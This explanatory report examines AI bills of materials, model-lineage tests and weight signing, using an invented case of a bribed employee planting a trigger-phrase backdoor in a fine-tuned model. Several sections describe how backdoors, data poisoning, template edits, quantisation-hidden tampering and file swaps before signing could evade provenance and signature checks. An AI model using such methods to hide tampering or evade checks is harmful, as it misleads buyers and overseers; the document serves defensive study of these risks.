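The dataset entry is easy to mistake for proof of what Tern trained on. If Tern hands over the 48,000 conversations, the shop can confirm that their hash is 77d0…b3c9, but Tern might have trained on something else. To show that the file was used in training, someone has to record the training run as it happens, for example with hardware that can prove which code it executed.

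To check the test score, the shop needs either Tern's 500 attempts at manipulation or new ones commissioned from independent testers. It shouldn't expect the model to withstand exactly 480 again, because even if the true rate is 96 per cent, two fresh sets of 500 can easily differ by a dozen through luck. A result of 470 would be unremarkable, but 400 would be a reason to contact Tern.

Tern's record doesn't include a claim of "no backdoor". An outsider couldn't confirm such a claim, though someone who found the autumn-leaflet phrase by chance could refute it.

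So buyers are to blame if nobody checks the hashes, but the lack of checks for backdoors is largely unavoidable. The base model entry falls between these cases. A false entry there does real damage because the shop relies on it to trace problems in Larkfield-7B.

### Testing a declared base model

Hugging Face has an optional field where publishers can name a base model, but nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier work that found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of the models on the site. If a supplier names a base model or claims to have trained from scratch, a buyer can test that claim.

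Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test that works even for rented models. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the new model tends to go on answering as its parent did. To find out whether model g derives from model f, the tester does the following:

1. Choose T short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be a bad one, since nearly every model would go on with "be".
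2. Send each prompt to g, to f, and to several control models that are unrelated to g, and keep only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer.
3. Compute the share of prompts on which g and f give the same token, μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)], where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the same share for g and each of the control models.
5. Conclude that g derives from f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

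The controls are there because no fixed level of agreement proves anything. Suppose TernDesk-7B matches Larkfield-7B on 40 per cent of 1,000 prompts. If the closest unrelated model matches it on 39 per cent, the result means nothing. If the closest one manages 30 per cent, the gap is roughly five times the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance would move it. (These figures are invented.)

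The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Its precision was 90 to 95 per cent, so 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs it flagged as parent and child were not. Its recall was 80 to 90 per cent, so it missed 10 to 20 per cent of the true pairs. A shop that tests Tern's declared base model and gets a negative result therefore shouldn't accuse Tern of lying, because a fair number of honest suppliers would also fail the test.

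The test has other limits. TernDesk-7B is larger than any model in the experiment. The share μ is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't show which of two similar models is the parent, and two models that share a parent may also resemble each other. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the supplier isn't trying to defeat the test, which is a more serious limit in a dispute about honesty. A supplier who knew about the test could alter the model's answers to hide the resemblance.

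A buyer with the weight file can test whether the model was derived from another whose weights are available. Fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values, whereas two models that start from different random numbers end up with almost unrelated weights at the same positions. Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in both files and compute the cosine between the samples, which is 1 when they are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

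Their tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others. They tested it on 15 public models whose makers had documented the parentage, comparing each with 8 candidate base models. It found all 13 true pairs and raised no false alarms on the other 107. That is impressive, but 107 pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3 per cent, and the two developers were testing their own tool. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no special hardware, so expense is not a good reason to skip the check.

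The tool compares a model with only 37 base models, and a supplier could have used a different one. It also can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers, because the new model's weights don't come from the old one. Tern could leave a parent of that kind out of its inventory without being caught by this test.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured how widely the attention weights, which govern how a model relates the words in a text to one another, were spread in each layer of both models. It then plotted each model's results as a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two curves was 0.927, while pairs of unrelated models usually scored between about 0.3 and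 0.7.

Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. The group's repository then went offline while the international press was covering the story, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. People argued for days about the similarity score of 0.927 before someone compared it with the scores for unrelated models. The score is well outside the usual range, but it is a single measure from an anonymous source and doesn't show how the resemblance arose.

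*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses model weights to test the hypothesis that two models were trained separately. The test confirms that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

The evidence is weaker for rented models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of single tokens that services return. Writer, a software company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own in-house model, but the distance between its answers and those of an open Qwen model was 0.141, close to the typical distance of 0.140 between two services running the same model. The paper makes no claim about intent and allows for benign explanations. The method can also misidentify a model's origin. One of Nvidia's models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3 that had undergone heavy further training, came out closer to Qwen than to any Llama model.

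The same paper compared 34 pairs of providers, each pair offering a model under the same name. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. A renter could therefore have an accurate record of a model and still be using one that behaves differently.

### "Unknown" entries and liability for false ones

Few buyers will run such tests in practice, but proponents of inventories argue that a written entry is still useful because it commits the supplier to a claim. A customer who later discovers that Tern built on another model can point to a false statement if Tern wrote "trained from scratch", but has only a grievance if Tern said nothing.

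This works only if suppliers can't leave awkward fields blank. Marking entries as unknown or withheld helps, because a supplier that writes "unknown" for a base model it downloaded has also made a false statement. CISA also wants inventory authors to have a process for handling questions about security-related information they have redacted. If an author withholds essential data about a component, the recipient may treat the inventory as incomplete.

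The guidance creates no legal duty, however, so any binding obligation has to come from a contract. In July 2026, lawyers at Foley, writing on the legal commentary site Mondaq, advised manufacturers to make AI vendors represent that their AIBOMs and provenance records are materially accurate and complete. They recommend audit rights in case inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure. If a vendor can't disclose certain details, the contract could provide for escrow or a third-party security review. They warn that a vendor's own attestation may not be sufficient evidence in high-stakes litigation or a forensic investigation.

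This is advice about what contracts should say, not evidence that many contracts say it or that any vendor has been penalized for a false entry. Liability also deters a supplier from lying only if it expects to be caught. A supplier runs a real risk of that if it lies about a hash or the base model it fine-tuned, but much less if it lies about training data, at least until a former employee talks or a court orders disclosure.

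Vague fields weaken the legal threat further, because a customer can't easily prove that an entry is false if nobody agrees on what it means. Friedman complained in Infosecurity Magazine that many of the G7 clusters are hard to define. It would be much harder to prove Tern wrong about "robust against manipulation" than about "withstood 480 of 500 attempts."

A warranty of accuracy would also give little protection against the bribed employee. Tern might be liable for a training description that omits his change, but it couldn't have corrected an entry it had no reason to doubt. A contract could make Tern pay for hidden behaviour whether or not it knew, and that might persuade Tern to guard its weights more closely, but the shop would still find out about the autumn leaflet from its refund bill.

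## The case for inventories as a base for other controls

Once somebody traces the refund bill to the altered weights, Tern and its customers have to find every other place where the same file is running. Proponents of inventories mostly have this stage in mind. The more careful ones expect a list to shorten the time between one person's discovery of the backdoor and everyone else's response, but not to reveal the backdoor itself. They also argue that signing, attestation and testing depend on the list.

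### A shorter list than the G7's

Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson make the fullest case in their June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank where Leiserson runs policy. They give three reasons for wanting AIBOMs:

- *Strategic:* critical services increasingly depend on other people's models and datasets, so organisations should manage these as supply-chain risks too.
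- *Economic:* sellers know far more than buyers about where a model came from. If buyers could see its sources, suppliers would have a reason to choose better ones.
- *Operational:* when somebody reports a flaw, the people who run a system can quickly work out whether it affects them.

The economic reason works only if buyers can believe the entries, and critics of paperwork doubt that they can. The operational reason requires less of the record, because a firm searching for a compromised model needs a correct name, hash and ancestry but not a guide to the model's quality.

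Friedman and Leiserson propose 18 basic entries, compared with the 48 they count on the G7 list, and add five they consider useful but not ready for general use. They also want every AIBOM to include an ordinary SBOM for the system's software.

| | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version or date, location | Name, version, identifiers |
| Integrity | Hash or equivalent | Hash or equivalent |
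| Terms | Licence, sensitivity | Licence |
| Source | Supplier, creator, link to documentation | Supplier, original developer, lineage, link to documentation |
| Not ready yet | Underlying sources, lineage, country of origin, processing history | Role in the system |

They object that the G7 list is voluntary, so it can't easily serve as a minimum, and that the G7 agencies drew it up without the open process, involving software firms and outside researchers, that produced the first US list for SBOMs. They also object that entries such as security controls and input-output properties are so open-ended that two conscientious suppliers could fill them in quite differently. Friedman told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he had heard someone call such free-form entries "metadata poetry". He said a language model might be able to parse them, but he was wary of basing risk decisions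 on a parser that can give different answers each time.

The proponents' list contains even less about behaviour than the one the critics attack. It has no entry for robustness, and readers have to follow the link to the documentation to learn a model's limitations. Friedman and Leiserson leave out intended uses and safeguards until people agree on a vocabulary for them. They want entries that a supplier can readily obtain, that help in responding to threats, and that look similar across organisations. A score like Tern's 480 out of 500 would not meet the last criterion, since every supplier chooses its own 500 attempts.

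Some entries in an inventory will often be empty. Proponents concede that details of training data will be missing "from precisely the suppliers whose models are most widely used", because the largest developers treat those details as trade secrets. They want the record to list each gap as a "known unknown".

### Records at several stages

Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the industry group SAFECode, argues that a single record at release isn't enough, because each stage of a model's life produces files that affect its behaviour. Ngo would generate a record at four points:

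1. After data preparation, with the version, licence and source of the training data.
2. At training or fine-tuning, with the weights, settings and library versions.
3. At deployment, with the configuration and the final model files, hashed and signed.
4. Whenever the model, its data or its software changes.

Records made at each stage could have helped Tern guard against its bribed employee. Suppose its training system automatically records the hash 9f2c…41ab when the run ends, and its release system later records the hash of the file it is about to ship. If the employee swaps the file in between, the second record will contain a different hash, e8b0…5f16, and Tern will have a reason to stop the release. Tern would know only that the file had changed, and harmless steps such as quantisation also change it. An employee who could edit the first record would also defeat the check. The records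 would not help the shop if Tern gave it only the last one.

For other people's models, Ngo suggests an "Analyzed" record, which a tool assembles from the model card, configuration files and code. This record helps find software libraries, but the tool copies the publisher's account of training and limitations. Ngo is too optimistic about models used through an API (a connection to a remote service), writing at one point that a signed record makes components behind an API traceable. Ngo later acknowledges that the record for a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. That is more realistic, though even the hash has to come from the vendor.

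### What each control needs

Proponents seldom spell out the claim that other controls depend on an inventory. It involves five steps:

| Step | What it needs | Possible without an inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | The hash of its weight files | Yes |
| Sign it | The hash and a signing key | Yes |
| Attach statements about its making and testing | The hash, and somewhere to find the statements | Yes, though a record is a handy place for the links |
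| Find every place it runs | A list of deployed systems, the models in each, and those models' ancestors | Only in a small organisation |
| Act | Each system's owner, what it can reach, and a replacement | Partly |

The claim therefore fails logically. Tern could sign the hash 9f2c…41ab as soon as training ended, even if the company had no inventory. An independent laboratory could test the file and sign a statement naming the same hash, and a buyer could check both.

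Anyone who signs a model split across several files has to list the hash of each file. If that list counts as an inventory, then signing requires an inventory by definition, but that gives nobody a reason to record a licence, a dataset or a labelling contractor.

An inventory helps a buyer notice a missing signature. Suppose a product contains four models and the supplier signed three. All three signatures will verify, and the buyer won't learn from checking them that a fourth model exists. A buyer with a complete list of the models would know to expect four signatures. This is a modest use, but it also applies to test reports, because a buyer can easily mistake a good report on one model for a report on the whole product.

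### Finding 30 systems among 400

The claim is much stronger as a practical one. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people. Participants discussed how to investigate and contain compromised systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the agency's report on the workshop highlights the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside dependencies.

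In an invented example, an insurer runs 400 AI systems, 30 of which derive from Larkfield-7B, version 1.0. Researchers report that somebody planted a backdoor in that model. Tracing one system's ancestry by hand takes an engineer four hours, most of it spent finding the right file and getting an answer from the supplier. The insurer can spare five engineers, who together work 200 hours a week.

Assume for now that each base-model entry, where there is one, gives the full line of descent:

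| Base-model entries | Affected systems the search finds | Systems left to trace by hand | Time to trace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every record | 30 of 30 | 0 | None |
| In 40% of records, the rest marked "unknown" | 12 of 30 | 240 | 960 hours, or nearly five weeks |
| In no record | 0 of 30 | 400 | 1,600 hours, or eight weeks |

The middle row is based on the earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent, and it assumes that the gaps are spread evenly. A firm that buys from commercial suppliers might have fewer or more gaps. The 240 unknowns include the 18 affected systems that the search misses and 222 that have nothing to do with Larkfield-7B.

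If the search tool treats an empty base-model field as "not derived from Larkfield-7B", it will return 12 systems, and the insurer will fix those 12 while the other 18 keep running. In one respect the insurer would be worse off than if the field didn't exist, because then it would know that it had to check everything. This is the practical argument for making authors write "unknown" in the field rather than leave it empty. TechTarget's *Why CISOs should automate SBOM management with AI* warns of similar false confidence when an SBOM is out of date.

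One missing entry can also hide many systems. Suppose each record names only the immediate parent. Twenty of the 30 systems come straight from Larkfield-7B, including TernDesk-7B, and other firms made the remaining ten by fine-tuning TernDesk-7B. With complete records, the insurer finds the first 20 by searching for Larkfield-7B and the other ten by searching for models derived from those 20. If Tern left its base model blank, the first search would return only 19 systems. The insurer would then have no reason to search for descendants of TernDesk-7B, so one blank field would hide 11 of the 30. A false entry would hide the same 11, and the insurer couldn't find it by checking the records that list no base model.

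Comparing model weights can partly replace lineage records. The tool modelDNA scans a model of this size in about two minutes, so if the insurer had all 400 weight files, it could compare them with Larkfield-7B in about 13 hours of machine time. The comparison would miss distilled models, and the insurer couldn't scan rented ones. But for ordinary fine-tuned models, it would be quicker than getting records from suppliers and wouldn't depend on their honesty.

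To run it, however, the insurer has to know that it has 400 systems and where their weights are. So the practical case is stronger for the list of deployed systems than for the lineage field, and a supplier can't provide that list. Tern's record can show that TernDesk-7B derives from Larkfield-7B, but only the insurer knows which of its departments run TernDesk-7B. Somebody has to combine the suppliers' records with the insurer's register of systems.

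Building other controls on inventories is harder than it should be. Friedman complained on Open Source Security that only one asset-management tool could read SBOMs, which are older and simpler than AIBOMs. "We aren't using this data well enough," he said, and he blamed security vendors.

After the search, the insurer still has to test the 30 systems or switch them off, since the backdoor may not have survived fine-tuning in all of them. To do that, it needs to know who owns each system and what harm the system could do in the meantime. In a commentary for SC Media (2026), Dana Simberkoff of the software vendor AvePoint says inventories should include owners, permissions and connected tools. The eighteen basic entries don't cover any of these, and a supplier would often have to guess at them.

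The example with invented hours shows how the saving arises, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI. The published figures come from ordinary software and are mostly assertions. The notes to *Episode 73* of the Tech Transforms podcast contain a claim that SBOMs across a company's products would save "thousands of hours a year". TechTarget promises an answer "in minutes instead of days".

### Would suppliers keep records if nobody asked?

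Proponents also argue that suppliers will keep proper records only if customers or governments demand them. On this view, an AIBOM requirement is worthwhile even if few customers read the AIBOMs, because suppliers must find out what is in their own products to comply.

Experience with SBOMs offers some support. Friedman and Leiserson report that more than 24 commercial and open-source tools were registered for a CISA showcase in 2024, three years after the first US list of minimum elements, and that one company's tracker listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations by June 2026. These figures show that official demand can create a market for tools, but they don't measure whether the products became safer. For AI, Friedman and Leiserson mention more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements, but they don't name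 the contractors.

Josh Bressers, the host of Open Source Security, described an aircraft manufacturer whose suppliers refused to provide SBOMs because the contract didn't mention them. Bressers, whose employer, Anchore, sells SBOM software, has concluded that "unless there's regulation, it's not gonna happen", although he also sees more customers writing SBOMs into contracts. Simberkoff, who also works for a vendor, agrees that voluntary effort won't be enough.

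But a legal demand doesn't always produce records. Congress has restricted federal purchases that involve chips from three Chinese manufacturers, and contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use those chips. Friedman said on the same podcast that nobody yet knows how to trace the chips, so compliance "looks like pinky swear". An AIBOM rule could likewise produce promises about training data instead of records.

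The United States never tested how an SBOM mandate would affect record-keeping. Friedman told CyberScoop that the 2021 executive order on software security was meant to make SBOMs mandatory for federal suppliers, which could have set a minimum for the whole industry. Instead, the budget office left the matter to individual agencies in a January 2026 memo. (Ngo mistakenly cites that memo as requiring SBOMs.) The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will provide a better test. Makers of products with digital elements must include a machine-readable SBOM in their technical documentation by 11 December 2027, and TechTarget gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Researchers could then compare record-keeping before and after, though the rule covers software components and doesn't require a record of a model's lineage.

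Proponents disagree about how soon to require AIBOMs. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* quotes a speaker who favours transparency but fears that "we're going to implement it before we know what it is". Friedman and Leiserson share the worry. They warn that if every agency writes its own list, suppliers will have to present the same facts in several forms and will probably lobby against any requirement. The model legislation in their memo therefore gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements with industry and others, and another 180 to write them into procurement rules.

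In the meantime, Friedman and Leiserson would require contractors to keep an internal inventory good enough for a "timely assessment" of new risks, without necessarily sharing it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for custom software and the third-party components in it. The drawback is that the customer sees only the supplier's assurance that the inventory exists. Friedman and Leiserson warn that self-attestation to vague requirements may not give suppliers enough reason to collect the data. They would rely on the law on false claims and on outside certification to keep suppliers honest.

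The institutional claim is plausible, and the aircraft manufacturer's trouble fits it well. But the evidence consists of a few anecdotes and some counts of tools and rules, mostly from people who sell or promote inventories.

### What proponents concede

Friedman has promoted SBOMs for a decade, but he makes modest claims for them. In a September interview, RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), he calls the SBOM "basic hygiene". He also says that companies which used to sell only SBOM tools have changed course because they realised that the point of having an SBOM is to use it. (Spice Labs, a supply-chain security company that he advises, sponsored the interview.) He returned to the theme in a November podcast, which Schleifer's *Software Transparency Is Changing* (2026) introduces as a discussion of why knowing what is inside software is "only the beginning".

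Friedman and Leiserson write that an AIBOM shows what a system is built from but "cannot fully capture the state or behavior of that system" at a given moment. They explain that a document written in advance soon becomes outdated because modern systems look things up, call tools and respond to users, and some create agents that last only until a task is done.

This is true, but the critics' objection would hold even if Tern froze the whole system, with no web search or tools. Suppliers might reduce the limit that Friedman and Leiserson describe by updating their records more often, but that would not help anyone read the weights.

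Towards the end of the memo, they concede more broadly that AIBOMs "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security". They argue that the records help people understand and respond quickly to new information about risks. For the insurer, that information was the researchers' report on Larkfield-7B. Until it appeared, even a perfect inventory of all 400 systems would have given the insurer no reason to search for that model.

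## What signing a model's weights proves

If a supplier signs a model, a buyer can verify the signature to check whether the files are the ones the supplier released, without waiting for researchers to report a backdoor. This requires the files and a signing key or account, but not an AI bill of materials.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format for signing models. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works with models of any size and file type.

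### From a folder of files to a signature

Suppose Tern releases TernDesk-7B as four files: the weights, a settings file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and a chat template (which arranges a conversation in the form the model expects). Signing and checking them takes five steps:

1. Tern's signing tool hashes each file, so that any later change to one of them will show.
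2. The tool writes every file's path and hash into one list, called a manifest. An attacker who combines genuine version 2.1 weights with the genuine version 2.0 settings will be caught, because that combination isn't on any manifest. If Tern signed each file separately, the mixture would pass.
3. Tern signs the manifest. An attacker can still write a new manifest to match altered files, but can't put Tern's signature on it.
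4. If Tern uses Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, the signature also goes into a public log. Tern can then find out if somebody else has been signing in its name.
5. The shop verifies before loading the model. Its tool checks the signature and the signer, recomputes the four hashes and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for the check to fail.

The second step protects only the files on the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that suppliers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights. An attacker can then change how the model behaves by editing a template, and the signature on the weights will still verify. Signing the whole release prevents this, but suppliers on open model hubs rarely do it. Extra files are a smaller problem because the OMS tool normally rejects files missing from the manifest, although Sigstore's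 *Releases* list an option that turns this check off.

For the third step, Tern could use a secret key that it keeps for years, but anyone who stole the key could sign as Tern. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry-backed Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of this danger. With Sigstore, a Tern employee logs in with a company account and receives a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. Tern then has no long-lived key to protect, though anyone who takes over the account can sign as Tern.

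The log is useful only if people read it. Nobody can delete an entry unnoticed, and *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the manual for an earlier release of the software, advises signers to watch for entries they didn't make. Google (2025) claims that, with Sigstore, "any user would get the exact same model". That seems too strong. If an insider signed a special version of TernDesk-7B for one shop, the shop's check would succeed, although anyone could see the extra entry in the log.

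The fifth step also depends on the shop's settings. The shop must name the signer it expects, or an attacker could replace all four files and sign the new manifest with their own account. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) adds that a missing signature must stop the model from loading, because an attacker who controls the download site can delete the signature. Such an attacker could also supply an old version that Tern really did sign, perhaps one with a known flaw, so the shop must also check the version. CoSAI recommends verifying just before the model goes into memory, which leaves an attacker less time to swap files after the check.

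### One altered file, two outcomes

A valid signature shows that the recipient's files match the manifest exactly and haven't changed since the holder of a particular key or account signed it. It doesn't show that the training was sound, that the model behaves safely or that the signer is honest.

Whether a signature can expose the bribed Tern employee's file, which contains the autumn-leaflet backdoor, depends on when he swaps it in. In the first case, Tern signs the original file, 9f2c…41ab, and the employee then replaces it on the download site with his own, e8b0…5f16. In the second, he makes the swap before Tern's release system signs anything.

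| The shop's check | Swapped after signing | Swapped before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Did Tern sign the manifest? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the signature in the public log? | Yes | Yes |
| Hash on the manifest | 9f2c…41ab | e8b0…5f16 |
| Hash of the downloaded weights | e8b0…5f16 | e8b0…5f16 |
| Result | The check fails and the model doesn't load | The check succeeds and the backdoor works |

The shop downloads the same bytes in both cases. In the second case, all five steps work as designed, and Tern has vouched for a file it would never knowingly have released. Tern wouldn't catch this by watching the log, because it would find only the entry it expected.

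CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. Like inventory records made at both stages, the two signatures would let Tern notice if the weights were swapped in between. They don't protect against data poisoning, which happens before there is a finished file to sign. If training on a poisoned web page gave Larkfield-7B a backdoor, Larkfield Lab's signature would cover the backdoor too, even if the lab signed the model the moment training ended.

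The CoSAI paper is mostly clear about this. It says that signing doesn't guarantee "model performance, fairness, or robustness", and it treats every signed statement as a claim by a particular party. Buyers decide whom to believe, and if a claim proves false, they trust that party less in future. This is a sensible way to handle lies that are discovered, but a well-hidden backdoor may never be discovered. The paper also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", but gives no legal argument for this. A signature on a backdoored file looks more like evidence against the producer, since it shows who released the file.

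The signer may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a page of instructions for customers, uses one of Meta's Llama models as its example. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the files. A customer who wants to know whether the files contain the weights Meta trained has to trust NVIDIA or find a signature from Meta over the same bytes.

### Compressed, converted and fine-tuned copies

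Fine-tuning, merging, compressing or converting a model to another file format changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI wants whoever makes the new version to sign it. Tern would verify Larkfield Lab's signature on Larkfield-7B, fine-tune the model, and sign the result. But the second signature doesn't show that Tern started from Larkfield-7B or that fine-tuning was the only change it made.

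This matters most for compressed models, because many people who run models on their own computers never use the original weights. They download a quantised copy, with about 4 bits per weight instead of 16, often from someone other than the original developer. That person could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that an attacker can produce an equally valid signature for a backdoored copy.

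Liu and Tsai propose that an outsider repeat the compression and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the copy is a faithful version of the original. They looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a popular file format for compressed models. Two repositories contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression under known conditions.

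The zero is partly due to the test's definition. GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor that made the file, so every repository was bound to fail on that point. By the more generous of two counting rules, the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the compression) were available for 148 of the 198 repositories.

Their attempts to rebuild particular files are more informative. They took four repositories from one publisher who had supplied the full-precision model, the calibration data and the name of the software release. From each they tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file. Using only what the publisher's page disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight. They then supplied two missing details and reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors:

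- *Which parts of the model got more bits.* The publisher had stored some parts more precisely than the standard "4-bit" setting does. Anyone can read this from the finished file, but the page didn't mention it.
- *How the software rounded numbers.* Some processors can multiply and add in a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference occasionally changes the scale that the software picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

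The second detail is easy to fix. In a separate test, Liu and Tsai told the compiler not to combine the two operations, and the platforms they tested produced identical files for all four compression types. On the one model they checked for quality, the change made predictions 0.06 per cent worse on a standard measure, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

When Liu and Tsai recomputed one calibration file from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 blocks of weights. So the publisher has to supply the exact calibration file and include its hash in whatever it signs.

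A buyer who can't get an exact match takes a risk by accepting a near one. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, scattered tampering with up to roughly 0.2 per cent of them, or 3 million weights, could be mistaken for ordinary rounding differences. The statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all.

Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a faithful copy of a backdoored model may be backdoored too. Rebuilding would catch someone who tampered with the model during compression, but not a bribed employee who changed the weights beforehand.

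Format conversion looks easy to reproduce, and Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced the one conversion they tried. Rebuilding is less promising for fine-tuning. To repeat Tern's fine-tuning, an outsider would need the help desk's private conversations, the order in which Tern used them and the random numbers from the run. The statistical tests for a declared base model can support Tern's claim that TernDesk-7B came from Larkfield-7B, but they can't show that the fine-tuning added only what Tern says.

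### Models behind a service

A shop that rents TernDesk-7B over the internet has no file to hash, so its inventory would list the hash as "unknown", as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises. Tern could send the shop a hash and a valid signature, but the shop couldn't verify that they match the model that answers its customers. A provider could switch to a compressed copy to save money without telling the shop, and services that offer a model under the same name sometimes give noticeably different answers.

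The provider could remedy this by signing each answer together with the identity of the model that produced it. Sharif proposes this in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and writes that no production system does it yet. The shop would still rely on the provider to name the right model, unless specialised hardware could prove which file it had loaded. But the signature would help in a dispute, because the provider couldn't later deny having named that model.

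### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, where signed models carry a badge. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so an insider could still swap files between training and release.

IBM signs models from its Granite family with Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and aimed at "security-conscious users", who have to run the check themselves.

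Google's model hub, Kaggle, prototyped a more convenient approach, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The hub signed each model on upload, using the uploader's account, then verified the signature and displayed the result. This would make it harder to pass off a model as Meta's from a lookalike account, but it wouldn't stop someone from uploading a backdoored model under their own name.

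Hugging Face, which hosts far more models, had no comparable feature in late 2025. A contributor to the signing project, ralphbean, notes this in the GitHub proposal *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* and adds that the project hoped to work with Hugging Face on one. Developers can still upload a signature to Hugging Face alongside their files.

Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's model-running software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which are short values like hashes, but leaves the customer to verify signatures. To do so, the customer has to find a 64-character code for the model, look up the matching version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate tool. This verifies the customer's new download rather than the copy inside the running software.

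Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, an open-source platform for running models, also reports that enforcement at this stage is still manual. Red Hat offers a tool that can block unverified models, but operators have to point it at the right models. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download step, and the project was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many downloaded models are signed or how many users verify the signatures.

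Cost doesn't explain the delay, at least for hashing. Kliukovkin timed downloads of random data the same size as real models, and 14 gigabytes happens to be the size of TernDesk-7B:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Download, hashing as the data arrive | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Download, then hash | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

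Hashing during the download adds almost no time. Hashing afterwards adds 7 per cent for the smaller model and 53 per cent for the larger one, mainly because the computer has to read the whole file from disk again. These figures come from one machine with a fairly slow disk, and they exclude the signature check itself, which shouldn't take longer for larger models.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for production systems that sign and verify very large models in real time at every stage of their life. That may be true for a developer who repeatedly saves and signs a terabyte-sized model, but hashing is fast enough for an organization that verifies one download.

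### Linking the signature to the inventory

A bare signature shows the shop who released which files. An AIBOM adds the information the shop needs to trace a problem, such as the base model, the datasets and the software libraries. The shop can combine the signature and the AIBOM only if it knows they refer to the same model.

Because a signature on an inventory doesn't cover the weights, a careful supplier signs the weights as well. Suppose Tern builds version 2.2 on a new base model, and a distributor mistakenly ships its files with the inventory for version 2.1. Both signatures verify because Tern signed both the files and the inventory. If researchers later find a backdoor in the new base model, the shop won't find that model when it searches its inventories, because the one it received lists the old base model.

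A hash in the record can prevent this. Tern's record for version 2.1 lists 9f2c…41ab for the weights, so the shop's software can look for that value on the signed manifest and raise an alarm if it's missing. This works less well if the two documents hash different things, such as one weight file in the inventory and eight in the manifest. ralphbean's proposal would have every signed statement about a model, including its inventory, refer to a single "root hash" computed from all the files in the release. The shop could then match the statements automatically, but it would still have only Tern's word that the entries are accurate.

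People involved in the project have suggested different ways to attach this information. Maruseac and colleagues were working with CoSAI to put details such as training data sources and hardware into the signature file itself. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping the inventory and other statements separate, each with its own signature. Test results and security reviews often arrive after a release, and if the model's signature covered a shared file of statements, adding a new one would invalidate the signature.

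Because the statements are separate, a distributor can remove one without breaking the model's signature. In ralphbean's view, buyers should guard against this by refusing any model that lacks the statements they require. The shop could insist on an inventory from Tern and a test report from a laboratory it trusts. But it can only insist on documents it knows to expect, so it wouldn't notice if the distributor had removed an unfavourable report from a second laboratory.

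## Whether verified training records reveal behaviour

Tern's inventory would be more believable if Tern didn't write it. Several research groups have built systems in which the training software, or the processor it runs on, produces the record while the model trains. Repeating the training afterwards is a poor substitute because a second run generally won't reproduce the same weights, as the Future of Life Institute points out.

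### A platform that watches the training

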